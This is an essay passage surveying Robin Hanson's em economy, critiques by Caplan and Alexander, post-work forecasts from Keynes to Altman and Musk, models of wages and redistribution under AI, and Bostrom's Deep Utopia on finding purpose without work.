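The first em accountant charges $38 an hour and keeps $34 after $4 in running costs. A second copy earns nearly as much, so the em makes more copies, and so do its rivals. An em can be copied as quickly as a file, whereas training another human accountant takes years. The number of copies keeps growing until one more would barely cover its costs. If growth stops when the wage is 10% above cost, the wage is $4.40 and there are about 9.1 million accountants. Employers still spend $40 million an hour on accountancy, but more than $36 million of it now pays for hardware, power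 and cooling.

If hardware gets cheaper, wages fall too. Thomas Malthus described this situation in 1798, in which population grows until most people earn just enough to live. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, severely criticizes the book but agrees in an Econlib post that the Malthusian model has failed for humans but suits minds that people can copy like software.

Hanson expects nearly all wages to be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) complains that the difference between wages 1% and 50% above subsistence matters to an em. A comment below the review, apparently by Hanson, suggests 10%.

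An em who works twelve hours a day and rests for the other twelve has to pay for twenty-four hours of hardware, which comes to $8 for each hour worked. Hanson's solution is the "spur", a copy that starts the day rested, works, and then ends or retires. A spur costs $4 an hour because it never sleeps. In the accountancy example, the profit from ten spurs working twelve hours each would pay for the original's twelve hours off. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work.

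### Fast minds in hot cities

Hanson thinks running an em twice as fast would cost about twice as much, at speeds from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He expects a typical em to run a thousand times faster than a human, so it would experience nearly three years in one of our days.

Such an em could hold a normal conversation only with someone nearby. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel fifteen kilometres and back, which would feel like a tenth of a second to the em. An em in London would wait more than half a minute for a reply from one in New York. Ems therefore crowd into a few dense cities, where removing heat is a major problem. Hanson calculates that cooling pipes would fill about half of a city's volume, bringing in icy slurry and carrying away nearly boiling water.

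He also expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people. If two accountants both cost $4 an hour but one does 10% more work, an employer has no reason to hire copies of the other. Hanson calls the copies of one person a clan. The successful clans would descend from people roughly as exceptional as Olympic champions, and most would be workaholics. Anyone less exceptional could still upload, but they couldn't earn enough to pay for their hardware and would have to live on investments.

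A poor em could make its savings last by running slowly. In Alexander's example, running at normal speed costs $100 a year and an em has only $10. At a thousandth of normal speed, it would need ten cents a year, which a 1% return on its savings would cover. It could then run indefinitely, experiencing about a week every twenty years, unless a war destroyed the data centre.

Hanson's account lets us imagine an ordinary day. A manager wakes up in a beautiful virtual flat and finds six things to do, so she makes five copies of herself. Each copy spends about an hour on a contract or a complaint, leaves notes and ends. She reads the notes, works until evening and has dinner with her husband, who comes from another clan and runs at the same speed. By the time she wakes up again, less than a minute and a half has passed in the physical world.

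In this scenario, humans can no longer earn wages but can get rich as owners. Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the em economy, based partly on how quickly factories can produce their own mass in machines. At that rate, $10,000 invested across the economy could become about $41 million in a year. Someone with nothing to invest would get nothing, and Hanson advises people to own assets that don't depend on wages.

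### Objections to the economics

In a 2016 list of criticisms on Econlib, Caplan calls the growth estimate the book's craziest claim. He expects bottlenecks in natural resources, planning rules and any task that ems do badly, and would be amazed if the em economy even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson's other evidence is that the economy grew much faster in each major era of history than in the one before. But there have been only three eras (foraging, farming and industry), so he is extrapolating from two jumps.

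Caplan also doubts that humans would keep their wealth. Hanson hopes that ems would respect human property because they would rely on the same laws, and because retired ems, like humans, would be slow and rich. But if a hundred generations of ems passed in one human year, and each had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within the year would be about 39%.

A more basic problem is that Hanson relies on studies of human workers, who have bodies and can resign. He argues, for instance, that employers rarely use pain to motivate skilled workers today, so they would rarely use it on ems. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them, and that the Soviet scientists who built Stalin's atomic bomb worked hard because they feared execution. He also expects employers to copy only the most docile people, so ems would behave much less like ordinary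 humans than Hanson assumes.

Alexander goes further, suggesting that employers could give ems the equivalent of permanent stimulants, or control the parts of the brain that produce pleasure, until they only wanted to think about the task in front of them. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people maintain useful relationships. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the sort of person the em economy would copy. This is a good argument only for keeping the human traits that are useful at work.

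### If AI comes first

The most damaging objection is that ems would arrive in a world already full of AI. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their own fields had come toward human level in twenty years. Their answers of 5–10% implied that reaching it would take centuries. Alexander objected that surveys of AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and that Hanson hadn't asked neuroscientists the same question about emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey of neuroscientists and recent progress in AI both suggest that Alexander was right.

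Cost is also a problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis, estimates that running one person at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class AI chips. At its central figure of 20,000, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 people. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, an em costs $40,000 an hour. If computing per dollar doubled every sixteen months, as on Kurzweil's curve, the cost would take about eighteen years to fall to the accountant's $4, and AI would also get cheaper during those years.

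Hanson answered the objection in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias. He argued that new technologies often leave room for old ones, just as people still walk although they have cars. Human brains are losing to computers partly because they can't move to better hardware, but ems could, and he thought they might then win back many jobs. He said his book would be a useful guide even if ems earned only 10% of world income, and he raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be useful from at least 5% to 80%. In 2026 he was still presenting the scenario, at a Foresight Institute meeting, under the title *The Age of EM*.

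The 80% looks far too high. Hanson's answer assumes that AI improves gradually and leaves many tasks that brains do better, but a superintelligence that could make emulation work would probably leave few. His reasoning about copying is stronger because it applies to any worker that runs on rented hardware, including an AI agent.

### A detailed future that readers dislike

Hanson's account of uploading, the most detailed one, describes a society where minds work long hours for little pay and most last less than a day. Most people who hope to upload want a longer and freer life than that, but Hanson considers this world good on the whole. His uploads, called ems, never go hungry or fall ill, their surroundings are beautiful, and most of them are glad to exist. He thinks a farmer from the past would find our lives just as strange, and he asks readers to try hard to see the em world as its residents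 would before rejecting it.

Some of Hanson's reassurances are unconvincing. He points out that nearly all animals and most humans in history have lived near subsistence, and Caplan replies that no parent would be comforted to hear this about their child. Alexander notes that ems' happiness proves little, because employers would have selected them for enjoying eighteen-hour days. He adds that the citizens of *Brave New World* are content too. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that many non-economists are terrified of future competition because they fear what firms will do to workers.

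Readers may also have different values from Hanson. Caplan asked him to rate some possible futures from 0 to 10 and published the answers on Econlib (2016). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out, 5 to one that reaches the age of em, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans go extinct a year after that.

A detailed account of uploading doesn't have to be bleak. The low wages come from one assumption, that anyone can make as many copies as they can pay for. If a law limited em accountants to a million, their wage would stay at $40 an hour, and each would have $36 of that left after paying for hardware, so they could afford time to sleep. Hanson's detail is useful because it shows which rule a more attractive future would have to change.

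### Who owns the computer

People who talk about living in the cloud rarely mention such rules. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on Cold Takes, concludes only that a world of digital people could be very good or very bad. Much would depend on who owned the computers and what the owners could do to the people inside.

Anna's case shows how soon the problem would arise. If the scan destroyed her brain, present law would probably treat her as dead. Her heirs would get the $300,000, and Bea would wake up as a file on a company's computer with no money to keep herself running. Even if Bea inherited everything, the money would pay for about eight and a half years at $4 an hour, or half that if she had to share it with Cleo. Hanson's ems rent their hardware too. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, fierce competition and easy copying would keep most of them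 near subsistence, so they would have little to fall back on if they lost their jobs.

Aaronson proposes that destroying the last copy of an em should count as murder, because the loss is permanent, but that destroying one of several copies is at worst like damaging property, because somebody can restore it. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford a backup at least every five minutes of their own time, so little would be lost. But under Aaronson's rule, a company could switch Bea off forever as long as it kept the file, so Bea would need a right to run as well as a right to exist.

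She would also need some control over her speed. A company could halve its costs by running her at half speed, and if it slowed her virtual surroundings equally, she would notice only when she contacted the outside world. Voting would need new rules, because a candidate could make a million copies of a supporter just before an election. Hanson thinks giving faster ems more votes might work, but only with intrusive monitoring.

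The right to make copies may matter most. Hanson's ems fear "mind theft", in which someone steals a copy and tortures it or puts it to work. He argues that slavery would bring little profit when wages are so low, and in the accountancy example a slave's owner would gain only 40 cents an hour over hiring a free em. But the first accountant clears $34 an hour, so theft would be most profitable in the early years, when the law had had the least time to adapt. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) list the mistreatment of AI systems that deserve moral concern as one of two dangers that AI developers must avoid, and a stolen upload would be one of the clearest cases.

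A right to control her own copies would protect Bea from theft, but not from low pay, because other accountants could still copy themselves. Keeping wages at $40 would require a limit on everyone's copying. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could impose one, but somebody would have to monitor computers worldwide for unauthorised copies.

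## The end of work: from Keynes to promises of universal high income

Hanson's ems work longer hours than almost anyone alive. Most people who look forward to AI hope for the opposite, a post-work society. The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known early forecast of something like it in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), at the start of the Great Depression. He predicted that by 2030 living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. He also predicted that people would work about fifteen hours a week, mostly because they would feel lost with nothing to do.

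Keynes based his forecast on compound growth. Capital that grows by 2% a year is about seven times as large after a century, and he expected technology to improve as well. He assumed there would be no important wars or increase in population. Both happened, but he was still right about income. Income per person is now roughly four and a half times its 1930 level in Britain and nearly six times in the United States.

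Keynes was wrong about working hours. Full-time workers in Britain and the United States worked nearly fifty hours a week around 1930, and they now work about 37 in Britain and a little over 40 in the United States. British hours have fallen by about a tenth each time income has doubled. At that rate, income would have to double eight or nine more times before the British week reached fifteen hours, which would take about 300 years at 2% growth.

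Keynes's prediction of a 15-hour week looks closer to the truth when work is averaged over a whole life. The average German worker works about 1,340 hours a year. Over a forty-year career, that comes to 53,600 hours, or about 17 hours a week between the ages of 20 and 80. People took much of their extra leisure through holidays, part-time work and long retirements.

Keynes supplied one explanation for the rest. He distinguished needs we feel regardless of what others have from the need to feel superior to them, and admitted that the second kind might be insatiable. A house near a good school goes to the highest bidder however rich everyone becomes, so a family that cuts its hours may be outbid. When wages are five times as high, an afternoon off also means giving up five times as much pay. And there is more to buy than in 1930. But these pressures exist in Germany too, where people work about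 a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans. German law guarantees four weeks of paid holiday and American federal law guarantees none, so working hours depend on institutions as well as on what people want.

Keynes expected hourly earnings to rise so much that people would choose to work fewer hours. He called unemployment caused by technology a temporary problem and didn't ask who would own the machines. In the modern promises, machines would make most people's labour unnecessary, so people would lose their wages rather than choose a shorter week, and would need another source of income.

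### Altman, Musk and Khosla

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, and asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. Since wealth would then come mainly from companies and land, he proposed taxing both to pay every American adult a yearly dividend.

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) contains more dates and less policy. It forecasts AI systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. It also briefly describes daily life, predicting that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but wrote only that a much richer world could consider policies previously out of reach.

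Elon Musk's vision is more ambitious and much less detailed. Since 2023 he has predicted a "universal high income", and in November 2025 he said that work would be optional, like growing vegetables at home, within ten to twenty years. He expects AI and humanoid robots to make this possible, but he hasn't said how much the income would be or who would pay it.

If a universal high income means $100,000 a year for each of roughly 267 million American adults, it would cost about $27 trillion a year, compared with a current national output of about $31 trillion. For that to take only a quarter of output, the economy would have to grow to about three and a half times its present size. That would take 62 years at 2% annual growth and 13 years at 10%, so Musk's date depends on growth that no rich country has ever sustained.

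The investor Vinod Khosla estimated in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024) that AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, and argued that governments would need something like a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. If all jobs involve the same amount of work, AI could do 64% of the total. Sharing the other 36% equally would cut a forty-hour week to 14.4 hours, close to Keynes's forecast. But with the same technology, employers could instead keep 36% of their staff on full time and dismiss everyone else.

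### Altman's dividend

Altman's 2021 proposal is specific enough to check. Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. He put American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, expected both to double in a decade, and assumed that the tax would reduce their value by 15%. There were about 250 million adults:

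($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 × 2.5% ÷ 250 million = $13,600

Altman rounded this to $13,500 a year. The doubling looks reasonable for companies, since the American stock market was worth close to $70 trillion by late 2025.

The 15% figure is much too low. If a company pays shareholders 3% of its value each year and they expect that payout to grow, a tax that takes 2.5% of their holding each year means they need a payout of 5.5% to do as well as before. For the same payout to equal 5.5% of the price, the price must fall to 55% of its old level. It would fall by just 15% only if companies were already paying out about 14% a year. If land falls by as much as shares, the dividend drops to about $8,700.

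Both figures are below the 2025 American poverty line for one person, $15,650. They are also in 2031 dollars, and consumer prices had already risen by more than a fifth between Altman's essay and late 2025.

Altman answers that the money will buy far more. If prices halved every two years, $13,600 would buy in a decade what $435,000 buys today. So the proposal's appeal comes almost entirely from falling prices, but he did calculations only for the fund. The fund also conflicts with the falling prices. Altman expects land to double in value because nobody can make more of it, and land is a large part of what people pay for housing.

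### What would happen to wages

*Moore's Law for Everything* predicts that labour will become nearly worthless. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less drastic conclusion with a simple model. The model assumes that computers can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, with a finite amount of computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

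Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy or delivering goods. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and live music, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows.

All bottleneck work eventually goes to machines, even if people are relatively good at some of it. If people kept all the lorry driving and machines did everything else, factories would make more each year, but the number of drivers would stay the same. Goods would pile up, and drivers' pay would climb until it was worth using compute to drive. It may never be worth using compute for some supplementary work.

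Wages then depend on how much compute a worker saves. Say a machine needs 50 units of compute to do an hour of plumbing, and one unit used elsewhere produces goods worth $1. Hiring a plumber for an hour frees compute worth $50, so employers will pay up to $50. At $60 they would use the machine. In general, a worker's wage is

W = A × C

where A is the value of what one unit of compute produces and C is the compute needed to replace the worker. People in supplementary jobs earn less than this, because otherwise somebody would automate the job.

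Total output is A × (Q + H), where Q is the supply of compute and H is the compute needed to replace all the workers. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, is therefore H ÷ (Q + H). With 100 million workers like the plumber, H is 5 billion units an hour:

| Compute an hour (units) | Output an hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
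| 5 billion | $10 billion | $50 | 50% |
| 50 billion | $55 billion | $50 | 9% |
| 500 billion | $505 billion | $50 | 1% |
| 5 trillion | $5,005 billion | $50 | 0.1% |

The plumber is no poorer in the last row than in the first, but the economy is 500 times as large and almost none of the growth has gone to workers.

The fall in labour's share of income could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one brain, which makes the computers equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If replacing a worker took as much compute as a brain, the world's computing power would have to double between sixteen and twenty-three times to match eight billion people. If AI can do the work with far less compute, labour's share falls sooner and the ceiling on wages is lower.

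How people experience the change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, machines first take over the tasks that need the least of it, and workers move gradually to the others. If compute is plentiful but nobody has a working algorithm for a task, pay can fall suddenly when someone finds one. Translators might earn a large premium for years as the last people able to do a necessary job, then lose it the week someone develops an algorithm that can do it.

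The assumption most open to challenge is that machines can replace everyone. Restrepo argues that enough compute makes up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if a tireless team of superhuman ones were available. Many people wouldn't, but football fans want to watch people play, even if robots play better. If the owners of compute spent 5% of their income on services that have to come from a human, the labour share couldn't fall below 5% and wages would grow along with the economy, but nobody knows how much they would spend this way.

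### When growth speeds up

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) ask what would make the whole economy grow faster. Their main answer is machines that can build more machines without human help.

At present capital and labour are complements, so adding one without the other is of limited use. A bakery with one baker gains little from a tenth oven. Growth therefore depends on making workers more productive, which rich countries have managed at about 2% a year. A robot that can bake and also help to build robots removes this limit. If each machine produces output worth half its own value each year, society reinvests 60% of that output, and a tenth of the machines wear out annually, the stock grows by 20% a year and doubles in under four years. If the machines also keep improving, the growth rate itself rises.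 Automating research but not production is less certain to have this effect, because research may run into constraints of its own.

Natural resources slow the process but probably won't stop it soon. They account for less than 5% of income today, and humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. In one version of the model, the supply of land is fixed and technology improves by 1% a year. Output then grows by 1.5% a year when capital earns a third of income, and by 20% a year when machines have replaced labour and capital earns 95%.

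Trammell and Korinek find that plentiful machines could raise or lower wages. Wages can rise if people and machines are good at different things, but they can fall if investment goes to robots instead of tools for workers. A landowner who would have bought a tractor for a farmhand might buy a robot farmhand instead, leaving the human farmhand to produce and earn less with older equipment. If equipment accounts for a third of the value produced where people work, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do. If robots improve by 20% a year, that technology would have to improve by more than 10% a year, about five times its historical rate.

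Restrepo seems to rule this out by proving that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, since workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But his starting economy contains only workers, and real workers also need land and tractors, which would cost more if their owners could earn more by using them for robots. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails when other resources are scarce. The proof also covers only total wages, so translators could lose most of their income while nurses earned far more.

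### Abundance for whom

Suppose output rises tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. For every 100 of original output, workers' total income falls from 60 to 50 and owners' income rises from 40 to 950. Everyone could be far richer, but most people would be poorer unless they owned capital or received some of the income from it. In the United States, the wealthiest tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of shares, and the poorer half hold about 1%.

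The wealth gap among owners could also keep widening. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would probably make inequality rise without end, because capital could grow without more workers. If two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90% of its returns while the other reinvests 50%, the first will be 1.8 times as rich as the second after thirty years at a 5% return. At a 20% return, it will be eight times as rich.

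Still, a very rich society could give everyone a good income without much sacrifice. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that even a tiny amount of redistribution would let the poor live like kings. If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it shared equally would give each person today's average output, about $90,000 in the United States. This is the strongest argument for Musk's promise, but it assumes that governments can collect the 1% and are willing to hand it out, and that people can get through the years before output has grown that much.

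### Ways of sharing it

Most proposals give people either money or something that earns money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), a post for Epoch AI, arranges them by how much control people get over the capital itself. A basic income gives people the least control, beyond their vote. A public wealth fund owns shares on their behalf and pays out dividends. "Universal basic capital" puts the shares in their own names. Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", in which everybody gets part of a powerful AI system's capacity, which they can use, sell or give away.

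These schemes can pay out the same amount in a good year, and differ mostly when something goes wrong:

| Scheme | If the AI company moves abroad | If a later government turns hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | the country may lose the tax | it can stop the payments |
| Public wealth fund | dividends continue | it can keep the dividends |
| Shares in people's own names | dividends continue | it has to confiscate property |
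| Slices of compute | depends on who runs the data centre | it can order the data centre to cut people off |

Governments can cut payments from public funds. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor halved it to help close a budget gap. Individual shares are safer from such cuts, but people can sell them when they are short of money, so Trammell and Ho expect some schemes to restrict sales. A right to compute can lose value as chips go out of date, though a right to a fixed share of the world's compute would keep its value much better than a right to a particular machine.

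At the extreme, Trammell and Ho consider giving each citizen some real equipment with a switch to shut it down, as a replacement for the power to strike. They admit that this might sound cartoonish, but it would give people a way to put pressure on whoever runs the machines, which the other schemes lack.

AI companies and their researchers have mostly recommended combinations of policies. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, assess eleven policies by their effects on welfare and democratic power, their feasibility, and how well they would last in different economic futures. Both work at Google DeepMind, but the DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, says its pieces aren't Google's official view. A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluates 24 measures and recommends a negative income tax as the foundation. Such a tax might pay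 $15,000 to someone who earns nothing and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so a person earning $10,000 would receive another $10,000, and someone earning $30,000 or more would receive nothing.

The advantage is that payments rise automatically as earnings fall, so nobody has to predict how many jobs AI will take. The total cost also rises, and would reach $4 trillion a year if none of the 267 million adults had any earnings.

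OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, along with higher taxes on capital and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, more than twice as long as the week Keynes predicted. It leaves governments and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund, which Altman had described in more detail five years earlier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, wealth funds and shared equity as options for a future with extreme unemployment, though Anthropic says it is "less certain about the right answers here".

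### Taxes, borders and power

Trammell and Ho deliberately set aside how governments would raise the money. About 85% of American federal revenue comes from individual income tax and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If wages shrink as a share of income, this revenue shrinks with them, just as more people need support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect governments to turn first to taxes on consumption. Those would also weaken once AI systems themselves used a growing share of resources, leaving governments to tax capital.

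*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates that the profits from AI could finance a basic income worth 11% of national output once AI is five to six times as productive as existing automation. This assumes that the public continues to receive 15% of those profits. Raising its share to 33% would halve the required productivity. In the United States, 11% of output is about $3.4 trillion, almost exactly what Altman's fund was supposed to pay, so this basic income would be similar in size and would also fall short of a high income.

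Other countries have a harder problem. Altman's dividend would go only to Americans, and the same $3.4 trillion divided among all the world's adults would come to less than $600 each. Anthropic says its framework started with the United States because the company is based there, though it intends the principles to apply globally.

*Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes taxing AI where people use it rather than where companies host it, so that countries without AI companies could collect revenue. Kenya, for example, could tax AI used by Kenyan banks. The proposal would do much less for the Philippines, where about 1.8 million people work in call centres and other outsourced services. If an American airline replaces its agents in Manila with AI, the airline and its customers are both in the United States, so the Philippines loses the wages and has no AI use to tax.

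Even a country with plenty of wealth to tax might stop sharing it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing labour with AI weakens a society's incentive to care about people, because the state and the rich no longer depend on their work. Bruenig (2026) is more optimistic in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired, ill or caring for someone, and existing welfare programmes already support many of them. Bruenig thinks more productive technology makes these programmes easier to afford.

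Bruenig is right that the programmes exist and work. But every welfare state so far has needed millions of workers and taxpayers, and those workers expect to grow old themselves. Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from a resource that needs few workers. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, shares its oil wealth widely. Kuwait and Qatar are generous to citizens but not to the migrants who do most of the work, and in Equatorial Guinea most people stayed poor while the ruling family became very rich. These cases suggest that countries should settle how to share the income from AI while citizens still have some power through their labour.

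### Jobs in 2026

Economic statistics so far show little sign of the end of work. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics research at Google DeepMind, wrote in late 2026 that AI agents had improved exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged". In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) suggest that this gap exists partly because people have been watching the skills of single agents, whereas firms need agents that can work together.

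The clearest early warning came in 2025, when Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. AI may not explain all of the drop, because software companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. A study of Danish workers the same year found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours.

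Economists have become more worried since then. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that more than 200 economists and figures in AI were calling for action on economic disruption. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for his scepticism about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim that AI was likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade. In 2024 he had estimated that AI would profitably take over only about 5% of tasks within a decade.

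Even losing 10% of jobs would be a long way from a post-work society. That is about 16 million American jobs, or 1.6 million a year over a decade, and American employers already lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million people every month. Most of those people find other work. The losses would be much more serious if they were concentrated in a few occupations or if AI could also do the jobs that people moved to.

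Restrepo's model gives a reason to watch the labour share. In American business, it fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But most of that decline came before AI could do much office work, so it is weak evidence about AI's effects.

Pay may be a better early sign of AI's effect on work than unemployment. Imas and his colleagues expect AI to affect wages before employment, which fits Restrepo's ceiling on what an employer will pay. An illustrator may keep every client but have to accept lower fees, because each client now knows what the work would cost with AI. Wages also stagnate for reasons unrelated to AI, so to detect this effect, economists would have to compare pay in jobs that AI can do cheaply with pay in jobs that it can't.

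## Bostrom's Deep Utopia: what people would do without work

If governments found a way to share the income from AI, people would still have to find things to do. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, has written about this problem twice, first in a short letter and then in a book of more than 500 pages.

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as the reader's possible future self, who asks the reader to help bring it into existence. This takes three transformations. People have to first make their lives secure, by defeating ageing and eventually moving their minds to "more durable media"; second, expand their minds beyond those of any human genius; and third, remove the roots of suffering from the brain and cultivate pleasure in their place. The letter gives a little practical advice, such as keeping liquid nitrogen ready as a backup, presumably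 to freeze people who die too early. But the future self offers "no blueprint for Utopia, no timetable or roadmap", and conveys its happiness mostly by asking readers to remember their best moment and imagine something far better.

*Deep Utopia* (2024) is written as lectures that students keep interrupting. Bostrom assumes that AI is safe, that people govern it well, and that technology has advanced about as far as it can. He asks what would make life worth living in such a world. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, he said the book "isn't trying to sell utopia". He hopes it will help whoever eventually has to decide what sort of future to build.

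### Shallow and deep redundancy

Shallow redundancy, in Bostrom's terms, means that machines do all paid work better and more cheaply, so nobody needs a job. The writer Calum Chace notes in a review that a few jobs might survive if customers wanted a conscious being to do them, but only until there were conscious machines. Deep redundancy means that no human effort has any practical use, including the effort people make for themselves and their families:

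| Activity | Under shallow redundancy | Under deep redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Earning a living | unnecessary | unnecessary |
| Exercise | still the way to get fit | tiny robots condition the body during sleep |
| Learning a language | still takes years of study | an AI edits the knowledge into the brain |
| Raising a child | still needs parents | a machine does it better |

Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom's answer to it is a culture of leisure that encourages hobbies, conversation, sport, spirituality and the arts. Someone who takes up the piano in such a society still has to practise, so practising has an obvious point. Under deep redundancy, she could wake up tomorrow a fine pianist without having practised.

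The most provocative example is raising children. In a passage Cuthbertson quotes in *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom suggests that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". That is believable for keeping a child safe or teaching it to read, but children also want particular people to love them, and a better carer doesn't provide that. Bostrom accepts something similar about a child's drawing, which parents treasure because of who drew it.

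Deep redundancy would probably come much later than shallow redundancy. AI and robots could take over paid work without changing anyone's brain, but editing a language into someone's memory would require knowing which of the brain's trillions of synapses to change. That is harder than building Kurzweil's link to the cloud. The first people to live without jobs would probably still have to study and exercise.

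### What could still make life good

Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress. With the most advanced technology possible, people could feel pleasure far more intense than any drug provides, without the squalor or the damage. He says this pleasure might be the most important single thing in their lives, although it is the least interesting to discuss.

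He then adds what he calls experience texture, meaning that people would take pleasure in something, such as a beautiful landscape or a mathematical truth they have understood. With enhanced minds they could appreciate art that is beyond anyone today. They might eventually exhaust the great works, but Bostrom points out that humbler pleasures renew themselves. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you had a century earlier. (That is a little over two cups a day.)

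People could also do things that are worth doing for their own sake, like walking a dog, or create new activities by setting themselves a goal. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose, and his example is golf. Golfers don't need the ball to be in the hole, but they adopt the goal of getting it there themselves with a club, so no machine can achieve the goal for them. People in utopia could set themselves far more elaborate goals in the same way, as long as the goals ruled out help from AI.

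Other people can supply purposes that aren't artificial. If a grandmother wants her grandson to play the violin at her ninetieth birthday, he has to do it himself, even though a robot would play better. Likewise, a community that sends robots to perform its rituals hasn't kept the tradition going. Bostrom expects many of the remaining natural purposes to come from such ties, which he calls sociocultural entanglement.

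Finally, he suspects there are "quiet values" we hardly notice now, such as honouring ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are present in the daytime but outshone by the sun. Once nobody had to fight hunger or injustice, people could reasonably give these values more weight.

### Whether invented purposes feel hollow

In his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls some of these solutions "a little gimmicky". In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest. This gives the climber a real reason to climb, and the person who made the pledge can feel useful for having provided it.

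This arrangement is circular, because the first person wants the climb only to give the climber something to do. The objection doesn't apply to the grandmother, who would want to hear her grandson even if he were very busy. It does apply to purposes that people create just to have purposes, and a society might need many of those because an occasion like a ninetieth birthday takes up only one evening.

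The gimmick has another weakness in what Bostrom calls a plastic world, where people can change their own minds at will. The sad person could remove the sadness in a second, so the climber would be risking frostbite to relieve a misery that the other person was choosing to keep.

Golf suggests that a goal can be arbitrary without feeling hollow. Chess is better evidence, because the best human players have had no realistic chance against the best programs for about twenty years, yet the game is more popular than ever. But chess players still have lives in which other things depend on them, and the game might feel different if it were all they had.

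Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could calculate from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift next year, there would be little reason to hold a weightlifting competition. His favorite idea, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is to have zones where utopia doesn't apply and a climber who falls really dies. Somebody would have to decide whether rescuers may enter if the dying climber begs for help. Alexander notes that this is a political question, and that politics might itself be a source of purpose, one that Bostrom barely discusses.

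People could also avoid feeling hollow by altering their brains. Chace cites Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in a Greg Egan novel, who has rewired himself to love carving chair legs and has made hundreds of thousands of them. Peer never feels bored, although his life is very boring. Anyone who thinks a good life is whatever satisfies the person living it has no reason to pity him.

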